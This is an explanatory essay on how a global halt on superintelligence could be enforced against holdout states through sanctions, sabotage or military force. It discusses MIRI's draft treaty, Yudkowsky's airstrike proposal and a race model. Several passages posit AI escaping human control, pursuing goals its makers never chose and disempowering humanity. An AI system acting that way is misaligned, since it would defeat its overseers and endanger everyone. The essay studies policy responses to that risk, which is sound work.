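# Coercing states that refuse a global halt on dangerous AI: sanctions, sabotage and force

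## Why a worldwide AI halt has to deal with states that refuse

Several proposals would halt the development of dangerous AI worldwide through an international agreement. The agreement would ban every state from developing AI above an agreed level of danger. A holdout state is one that stays outside the ban, leaves it or openly breaks it, and continues to develop such AI. Because a single holdout could make the ban fail, some proposals would enforce it with sanctions, sabotage or military force.

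The main target of a halt is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, turned that demand into a draft treaty. The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,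 four times the limit. Training on this scale requires thousands of specialized AI chips, so the draft would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Research into better training methods would stop too, because such methods have cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. People could keep using the AI they already have.

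Advocates want a worldwide halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI. An automated process trains a modern AI by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers do not write its goals by hand, and nobody can determine them by inspecting the numbers. A superintelligence might therefore pursue goals its makers never chose, and disempower or kill humanity in the process. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that making such systems safe may take decades of research. A halt would also hold off other dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons and mass unemployment, so a government could support it without believing the extinction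 argument.

### The argument for coercion

The case for backing a halt with force has three premises and a conclusion.

1. One uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, endangers everyone.
2. Some state may refuse to join a halt, or may join and cheat.
3. Persuasion and benefits may not move that state.
4. So a halt needs means to stop the state's project against its will.

The second and third premises can be worded with "may" because someone who accepts the first does not need refusal to be likely. Even a small chance of losing everything justifies substantial precautions. But the conclusion also depends on the means working and doing less harm than the project they stop.

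Some critics of the first premise doubt the technology. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the idea that AI could improve itself at runaway speed, and the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply to Fearon that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Other writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at good values by itself. Rendall and colleagues would not rely on this, because philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and a system with that insight might not act on it. The "anywhere" in the premise is harder to attack, because if the danger is real, the least cautious developer decides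 the outcome, however careful the others are.

The second premise is disputed as both too weak and too strong. Critics of a halt think some states would almost certainly refuse. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue nearly the opposite in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a government that understood the danger would have no reason to rush toward its own death. Even North Korea has not used the nuclear weapons it built in defiance of international law.

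Who is right depends on how bad a government thinks losing control would be, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have put that into a game-theoretic model. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both. When the leader pauses, the follower also prefers to pause only if

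C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

Here C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). The chance that a racer's AI stays under control is s (0.85), σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both behave alike. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) and a 90% chance that the leader would win (P = 0.9), the follower pauses only if it thinks losing control is at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning safely is good. The matching formula for the leader gives a threshold of about 1, even when the follower races. If C is between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest.

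So a state can seriously fear losing control and still refuse to halt, because it is behind and thinks the gamble is worth taking. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its model is simple, with two players, a single round, and the same C for both. According to the paper, more players would probably shrink the range in which pausing is rational. The model doesn't include enforcement, but coercion would enter it as anything that lowers the follower's chance of winning or the value of the prize.

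The halt's own advocates are hopeful about the third premise. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post about states outside the treaty, proposes to offer members supervised computing power and to help poorer ones with the costs. A government could still refuse after hearing the warnings and being offered the benefits, because it judges the odds differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They write that military force "may be required" against a state determined to press ahead. Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for a willingness to bomb rogue data centers. A government that sincerely sees the odds as this leader does is an awkward target because it does not think it is threatening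 anyone.

A reader can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of superintelligence seriously, but they expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build it on widely accessible hardware. A coalition would then no longer have a small set of sites to monitor or attack. They think it may be more feasible to steer AI toward technologies that favor defenders. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favor the attacker, and that defenses may come too late even where they are possible. The dispute is unresolved, and it bears more on how long a halt could last than on whether one could start.

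### How a holdout unravels an agreement

A state that refuses to join a halt can undermine it well before building anything dangerous. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describe several ways this can happen, which reinforce one another. The parties fear that a less careful state will overtake them. Researchers move to where their work is legal, and even a few can matter a great deal, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research. Smugglers can send chips to the holdout. Parties can also run secret research on its territory, out of inspectors' sight, and that possibility gives every party grounds to suspect the others. Companies under the ban lose business to competitors outside it and lobby their governments to leave, while small states object to the cost of monitoring the outsiders. If the holdout then races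 to build superintelligence and the parties doubt they can stop it, those with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race too.

How soon a follower could matter depends on how far behind it is. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese companies made the strongest open models in Epoch's data, so the gap roughly indicates how far China trails the United States. One of those models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly six times the limit in the MIRI draft.

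Four months probably understates the followers' lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. Even so, a leader that stopped alone would lose its lead in well under a year. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries halted and nobody else was bound, the next developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. They do not claim to know how much longer it would take to get from matching today's best models to building superintelligence.

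These figures apply to followers who can get chips. A holdout without them is much less of a threat, and the supply chain is narrow. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off nearly anyone else, and a holdout's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. The MIRI Technical Governance Team bases much of its confidence on this point. But a cutoff would not stop a holdout from using the chips it already has in the meantime.

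### The enforcement ladder

A coalition can coerce a state through an enforcement ladder, a series of steps from the mildest to the gravest. The first is diplomatic pressure, in which governments protest, refuse visas and isolate the state. Export controls deny the state the goods its project needs, above all AI chips and the machines that make them. Sanctions restrict its wider trade and finance, so that refusing the halt hurts the whole economy. The next step is sabotage, in which the attacker does damage by cyberattack or physical means without admitting it. The last is open military force, most plausibly a kinetic strike, which destroys a site with bombs, missiles or drones.

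A coalition would not have to escalate one step at a time. MIRI's team want export controls on outsiders from the start, whatever those states are doing. Lack of time could also force a coalition to skip steps. Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it decides to break the rules, to reach the forbidden capability, and sanctions that take years to work can't stop a breakout that takes months. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft may leave breakout time too short because it allows existing chips to remain. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using safe AI, and they count on verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

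The steps also differ in whether they work by deterrence, denial or punishment. Deterrence threatens a penalty so that the state never starts. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it when they ask the great powers to be "crystal clear" that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. Denial makes the project fail, whatever its government wants. Export controls do this slowly, while sabotage and strikes do it quickly. Punishment imposes the penalty afterward, as sanctions do when a state has already broken the rules. It is a workable last resort for most offenses but would be of little use against superintelligence, because on the first premise a finished system may leave nobody to punish or to do the punishing. Deterrence has a related weakness, since a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant may also expect to escape the threatened penalty. If deterrence fails,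 only denial is left, and it has to succeed before the project is complete.

That timing determines whether force is pre-emptive or preventive. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin, while preventive force is used against a threat that may arise later. The law treats the two very differently. A country training a forbidden model is not about to attack anyone, so a strike on its data center would almost always be preventive, even if the attackers called it self-defense. Preventive war still has a long history, and Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to it when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

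Much also depends on whether the target joined the agreement. A party that cheats has already accepted inspections and declared its chips, so the hard part is finding its hidden project. If the other parties find it, they can enforce rules that the cheat agreed to. Under the MIRI draft, even a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters. It also remains subject to Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures, up to limited military force, to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. A state that never joined has not agreed to any rules and admits no inspectors, but it may own few chips, in which case export controls could be enough. MIRI's team cites the pressure on North Korea and Iran as precedents, though North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

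A great power might join the halt and cheat, or refuse to join. Either way, it already has the chips and can retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the temptation to attack would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at speed. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by making the United States and China its founding members. If either refused, the coalition meant to coerce other states would not exist.

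## The 2023 call to bomb rogue data centers

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal to enforce a halt by military force. He was answering an open letter that asked for much less.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but it had no provision for a country that refused. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

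Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, as he argued in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", published on 29 March. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that learning to make a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He added that researchers could not learn from a failed first attempt because they would be dead.

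### What the article proposed

The proposal begins with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky considered exempting AIs trained only on problems in biology, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all. Governments would shut down existing large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad, and governments would track every GPU sold. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

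The article became notorious for a sentence about countries outside the agreement. If intelligence shows that such a country is building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The article goes straight from tracking chips to an airstrike, with no intermediate enforcement steps. Defenders assumed, reasonably, that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first. Yudkowsky later confirmed this for diplomacy, but he did not say it in TIME. He also gave no figure for the cap, no minimum size for an illegal cluster, and no procedure for assessing intelligence about a suspected cluster. As written, the proposal would let the coalition strike a cluster simply because it was being built, without proof that anyone was training a dangerous model. Yudkowsky later called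 such a strike pre-emptive, though by the usual definition it would be preventive.

### The passage on nuclear war

The article's next paragraph caused much of the dispute. It says governments should tell one another openly that they consider preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". It also says nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

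These are two separate claims. The first, that extinction would be worse than a full nuclear exchange, is fairly easy to accept, because a nuclear exchange could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors. Even someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone can agree with it.

The second claim is about policy, and it doesn't follow from the first, because a ranking of outcomes says nothing about how likely they are. In simple expected-value terms, a strike is worth its nuclear risk only if

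Δ > q × L

where Δ is the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of extinction, q is the chance that it sets off a nuclear exchange, and L is the harm of that exchange as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Suppose q is 10% and L is 0.3. The strike then has to cut the chance of extinction by more than 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the cluster has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this for good. Someone who is nearly certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky is, gets a reduction of about 5 points and would strike. Someone who puts that chance at 20% gets 1 point and would not.

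The figures are invented, and changing them can change the result. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might set L at 0.05, and at that value even the second person would strike. The result also depends on the target, because q is close to zero for a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. So a reader can fully accept Yudkowsky's ranking and still reject most of the strikes it might seem to justify.

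The passage also concerns what governments should announce, and if the announced threat works, no strike is needed. But a coalition that would never carry out the threat is unlikely to be believed for long, so supporters can't treat it as a bluff that commits them to nothing.

### Headlines and a question at the White House

Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a harsh but defensible summary of Yudkowsky's ranking, since he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. The story itself is less accurate. It says he urged the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continue the research and wanted the great powers not to stop short of a full nuclear exchange, but he wrote neither. The only attack in his TIME article is an airstrike on a data center. However, he didn't say who would use nuclear weapons first in the exchange he was willing to risk,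 which made the passage easier to misread. Even some readers who knew his work well took it as a call for nuclear strikes, and at least one of them withdrew the claim after rereading it.

Vice made a stronger argument about escalation. It took the United States and China as the relevant countries, and argued that an airstrike by either on the other's data centers would start a war. Yudkowsky wanted both countries in the agreement, but his sentence about "a country outside the agreement" makes no exception for great powers. If China had refused to join, his proposal could realistically have led to the war Vice described.

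Other outlets stayed closer to the text. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics put Yudkowsky's words in its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Futurism also quoted the sentence correctly, but presented the airstrike as the penalty for anyone who violates the ban. That makes the proposal sound more conventional than it is, because the state in Yudkowsky's sentence never accepted the ban.

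The article came up at a White House press briefing the day after it appeared. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. He then quoted a MIRI expert's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre answered that a comprehensive process was in place and pointed to the administration's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Yudkowsky and the reporter as Fox correspondent Peter Doocy.

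Doocy asked about extinction and then whether AI could become self-aware, but not about airstrikes. He shortened Yudkowsky's warning to say that everyone will die unless there is an indefinite pause. Yudkowsky had written that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. He probably would not have minded the change, since he thought only a pause would prevent such an AI from being built.

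### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter within days. He wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He argued that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons, even if the country that built it threatened to use nuclear weapons. He accepted the risk that the other side would retaliate, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

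He put this in print to prevent miscalculation. In his example, Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that a large GPU cluster might annihilate humanity, and Russia is building one. He argued that the three allies would not think it in their interest to let Russia finish, even if Russia were certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia needed to know this beforehand, so that it did not count on the allies backing down. He added that the warning would be just as important if the allies were wrong about the danger. That is right, but it only supports announcing the policy once governments have decided on it, and doesn't help them decide whether to adopt it. The example also goes further than the article, where he had written of "some risk" of a nuclear exchange.

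Critics replied that it makes little difference to the people killed whether the first nuclear weapon is fired in the attack or in the retaliation. They also objected that a treaty normally binds only the states that sign it, so bombing a state that never signed is not treaty enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded that an alliance that did this would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent, and argued that a ban every country had to join voluntarily would be hopeless from the start.

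Some of his defenders compared the holdout to a state that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and openly made biological weapons. Other governments might well use force against such a state even though it had not signed the treaty. The comparison is fair to people who already accept the first premise of the case for coercion, that one uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone. But governments broadly agree that a biological weapon is a weapon, while a data center looks like ordinary infrastructure to anyone who doubts the premise.

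Yudkowsky thought governments were very unlikely to take the advice. In a TED talk that April (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he again spoke of risking a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data center "in a non-signatory country", then said that he did not expect this to happen and that he expected everyone to die. He meant the proposal as an account of what survival would take. Asked after the talk where he drew the line, he said that stopping AI would take states and international agreements, and that individual violence would not work. He also claimed that all international agreements tend to rest on force in the end. This is too sweeping, because most trade and climate agreements rely on reputation and on the prospect that if one party stops cooperating, others will too.

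The charge that Yudkowsky was inciting violence is the least accurate of those made against the article. The article addresses governments and never asks a private person to attack anything. In his 2023 reply, he credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching writers to admit that politics rests on force. He thought anyone who proposes a treaty should admit that it may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. Some readers still found it odd to avoid the word "violence" for an airstrike, and they have a point about the word, since an airstrike kills the people in the building whoever orders it. But accusing Yudkowsky of incitement means claiming that he encouraged illegal attacks, and he did not.

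### The book's position on force

MIRI, which had long favored technical research over policy, announced a turn toward policy in January 2024. Its staff's draft treaty and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were both published in 2025. The book's online supplement is calmer than the TIME article but takes nearly the same position on force. It reserves force for a state that presses ahead "in the face of international pressure", so other kinds of pressure come first. To save the human race, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even war if the other state chose to escalate.

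The supplement does not rank extinction above a nuclear exchange. It doesn't rule out a nuclear exchange either, since a nuclear-armed state could choose to escalate a war into one.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, which they describe as an attempt to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. The strike shows that a government will bomb a technical program it considers dangerous enough. Like the Osirak strike, however, it is an incomplete precedent for bombing a holdout. Iran and Iraq had both accepted the rules by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

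### Lawful force and private violence

The question of private violence returned in 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Some people blamed those who warn of extinction, arguing that such warnings will eventually lead someone to attack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April, Yudkowsky (2026) replied that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, as he and others were doing, but cannot be responsible for every disturbed person who hears them. Most of the essay argues that the force he wants is different from the attack.

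Yudkowsky's first argument is that force under law is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, and those who follow the rules will not face it. In his example, the state will eventually use force against someone who refuses to pay taxes and resists arrest, but everyone knows this and can avoid it by paying. A private attacker offers no such assurance. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this doesn't make every law just, but he thinks most people rightly feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for street violence.

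The second argument is that private violence would not achieve its aim. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. If one researcher died before making the next advance, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's deaths, not save 5% of humanity. Driving data centers out of one country would not help either, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be just as deadly. On this view, only a worldwide ban can work, and only states can impose one. Yudkowsky had taken a similar line on the companies in 2025. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reported that he told the New York Times that some were worse than others but that the law should treat them all alike.

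The second argument is probably more persuasive to anyone who expects extinction, because it doesn't require them to value the rule of law above survival. But it depends on people and companies being as replaceable as he says. That is plausible for companies, given the huge demand for AI chips, but harder to check for individual researchers.

Readers who replied to the essay disputed both arguments. One accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. The reader wrote that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the Crown was breaking, and that plenty of states use violence capriciously. More of the replies were about whether violence fails. One reader doubted Yudkowsky's claim that statistics favor nonviolent movements, because movements that win by violence tend to hide or excuse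 it afterward. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, gave an 80% chance that violent protests don't work.

The argument from predictability is also somewhat weaker between states. A person who refuses to pay taxes lives under a legislature and courts. A state that never signed the halt has no legislature or courts above it in the same sense, and the coalition would write the rule, judge the breach and launch the missiles. A clear warning can make the strike predictable and give the state a chance to avoid it, but it doesn't make the strike lawful.

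The essay keeps the 2023 position and adds some of what the article left out. In its main example, North Korea, which Yudkowsky says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China first tell it to shut the site down, then destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refuses. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, and he would not let fear of such retaliation stop the strike. He illustrates the danger of vague warnings with a view among historians that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British diplomatic language for softness.

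This is an easier case than his 2023 example, in which the holdout was Russia, with thousands of warheads. In the book's online supplement, Russia is among the powers that would threaten the holdout, and in the 2026 example the holdout is a poor, isolated country facing the United States and China together. The later examples may well be more realistic if the great powers agree on a halt, but they leave out the case that alarmed his critics most, a holdout with a large nuclear arsenal.

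Yudkowsky complains in the same essay that opponents put "bombing datacenters" in quotation marks, though he never wrote those words. The phrase describes an airstrike accurately enough, but by dropping the word "rogue" it leaves out the agreement that the strike is supposed to protect. He answers a second invented quotation, "nuking datacenters", by saying that a conventional missile would do. He says TIME gave him one day to write the article, and that he had thought he was phrasing that part quite carefully.

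## A draft treaty that provides for force

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 that supplies the procedure missing from Yudkowsky's TIME article. Most of its fifteen articles are about counting, moving and monitoring chips. Article XII lets a party sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence.

### The limits and what breaking them implies

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that would run the agreement. The developer may use only approved techniques and needs written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models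 above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

The cap on unmonitored chips is 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100s), which is low enough to support these training limits. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster under the cap could break the ban only very slowly. Each party would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and move them to declared sites.

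Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, and slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. This is a reasonable precaution, but under the draft's definitions, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Before using force, a coalition would not have to prove what a government intended, which is usually the hardest thing to prove. A training run below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger could therefore open the way to an attack.

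### From a suspicion to a penalty

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of hiding a cluster notifies that party, the head of the Technical Body, and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and at first consists of the United States and China. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues think even five may prove too long.

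If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Article X requires credible information and the Council's consensus for such an inspection. Once the Council calls the inspection, the suspected party must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year unless the Council raises the limit.

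If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the offender surrender its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. It does not have to take these steps in order.

The fixed deadlines add up to about six days, but the draft sets none for the Council's own decisions. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 1.2 days, so a cheating state could finish a banned run before its explanation was due. A model just over the limit is very unlikely to be a superintelligence, which makes this less alarming. Still, the procedure is better suited to stopping a program that lasts for months than any single run. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling before using force, but they concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

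### What Article XII permits

Article XII is based on the claim that an attempt to build superintelligence anywhere threatens every party, and that the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter may therefore cover pre-emptive action. This reading of the Charter is contested, and critics also dispute whether the United States and China can legitimately enforce such a rule against other states.

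The article applies when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Any party may then take Protective Actions that are "necessary and proportionate" to stop it. The party may launch cyberattacks, seize chips, carry out military strikes on AI hardware or physically disable particular sites.

Under the draft, force should be the last resort. Trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement is stricter, allowing force only in emergencies or after the alternatives have run out. This difference matters because almost any training run in progress is time-sensitive.

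The draft also lets a single party take a Protective Action based on its own reading of the evidence. The Council may recommend one, but its approval isn't required. No party has to act, either. As MIRI points out, the agreement does not oblige members to enforce the ban against outsiders, only to assist "reasonable measures" or at least not impede them. The credibility of the threat of force therefore depends on how willing some member is to carry it out.

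The draft limits what the attacker may do. It must keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action to annex territory, change a government or take resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the project has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and can penalize the attacker as it would any other violator. In return, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate against it.

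These rules would restrain an attacker that cares about its standing with the other members, but they are weaker against one that doesn't, because the review comes only after the attack. The duty to publish also fits badly with sabotage, which works partly because the attacker doesn't admit it. A party that sabotages a data center would have to admit it fairly soon or keep claiming that it still can't publish for security reasons.

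The review has a worse gap. The Council decides by consensus, and a finding of misuse would presumably need consensus too. If the United States or China carried out an unjustified strike, it could block the finding against itself.

### Why the draft mentions force at all

Most arms-control treaties leave military enforcement implicit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its governing bodies recommend measures against a violator and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, but it does not explicitly authorize individual members to bomb a factory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could also have left military enforcement implicit.

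They give two reasons for being explicit. The first is deterrence, which they consider central to the agreement and which works better when everyone knows what will happen. They mainly want to deter any government that sees superintelligence as a prize and would not be put off by warnings about extinction. The second is that a clause about force can set conditions on its use.

The argument about conditions is more persuasive. If governments became convinced that a foreign data center might kill everyone, some would consider attacking it whatever the treaty said, and having agreed on limits beforehand would then help. Clarity about deterrence has a drawback that Scher and colleagues consider less fully. A party that wanted to destroy a rival's data centers for commercial or military reasons could cite Article XII, and the presumption about intent would make its case easier to argue. Some governments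 might also hesitate to sign a treaty that lets any other member decide to attack them.

Scher and colleagues would answer that ordinary nonproliferation isn't strict enough. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has lived with those four failures, but it could not live with even one failure of an AI halt if a single uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone.

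### States outside the agreement

A state that never joined isn't entitled to the notice or the five days to reply, because Article XI covers only disputes between parties. The Council may ask such a state for information, but the state doesn't have to answer. Members therefore get a kind of due process as well as access to chips.

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need approval to sell them other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet or using AI models hosted in member states. The draft encourages but does not require members to spy on suspicious projects abroad. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) also proposed direct action against smuggling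 rings and said that persistent holdouts might have to become pariah states like North Korea. If all of this fails, the coalition moves on to disruption under Article XII, which applies to members and outsiders in the same words, although the number of steps before it differs.

### An outsider with 5,000 smuggled chips

Suppose a mid-sized country without nuclear weapons has stayed out of the agreement. It buys 5,000 H100s from smugglers and installs them in a new building, and a member's intelligence service finds the site. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $160 million, which many governments could afford. The quantity is realistic, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

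Export controls have already failed to keep these chips out, though they can still stop the country from getting more. The coalition can demand that the country close the site, and it can freeze the country's assets, refuse its officials visas and impose sanctions. None of that would prevent a first violation, because by the draft's figures 5,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days.

On the same chips, a larger run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, would take around 23 days, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly eight months. If the holdout uses widely known methods, the coalition probably has months to apply pressure, and a strike in the first week would be hard to call necessary. Better methods would shorten this time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed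 about sevenfold. A holdout that made a comparable discovery could finish the eight-month run in about a month, and the coalition might not know about the discovery.

The draft handles this case fairly well. The United States and China together could isolate such a country, and could destroy the site if isolation failed. The weak point is who decides that time has run out. A hostile neighbor that belongs to the agreement could declare the situation time-sensitive on the first day and bomb the site while Washington and Beijing still preferred sanctions. The Council could condemn the neighbor afterward, since neither of its members would be the accused. But the target has never promised not to retaliate, so the strike might start a war that the Council didn't want.

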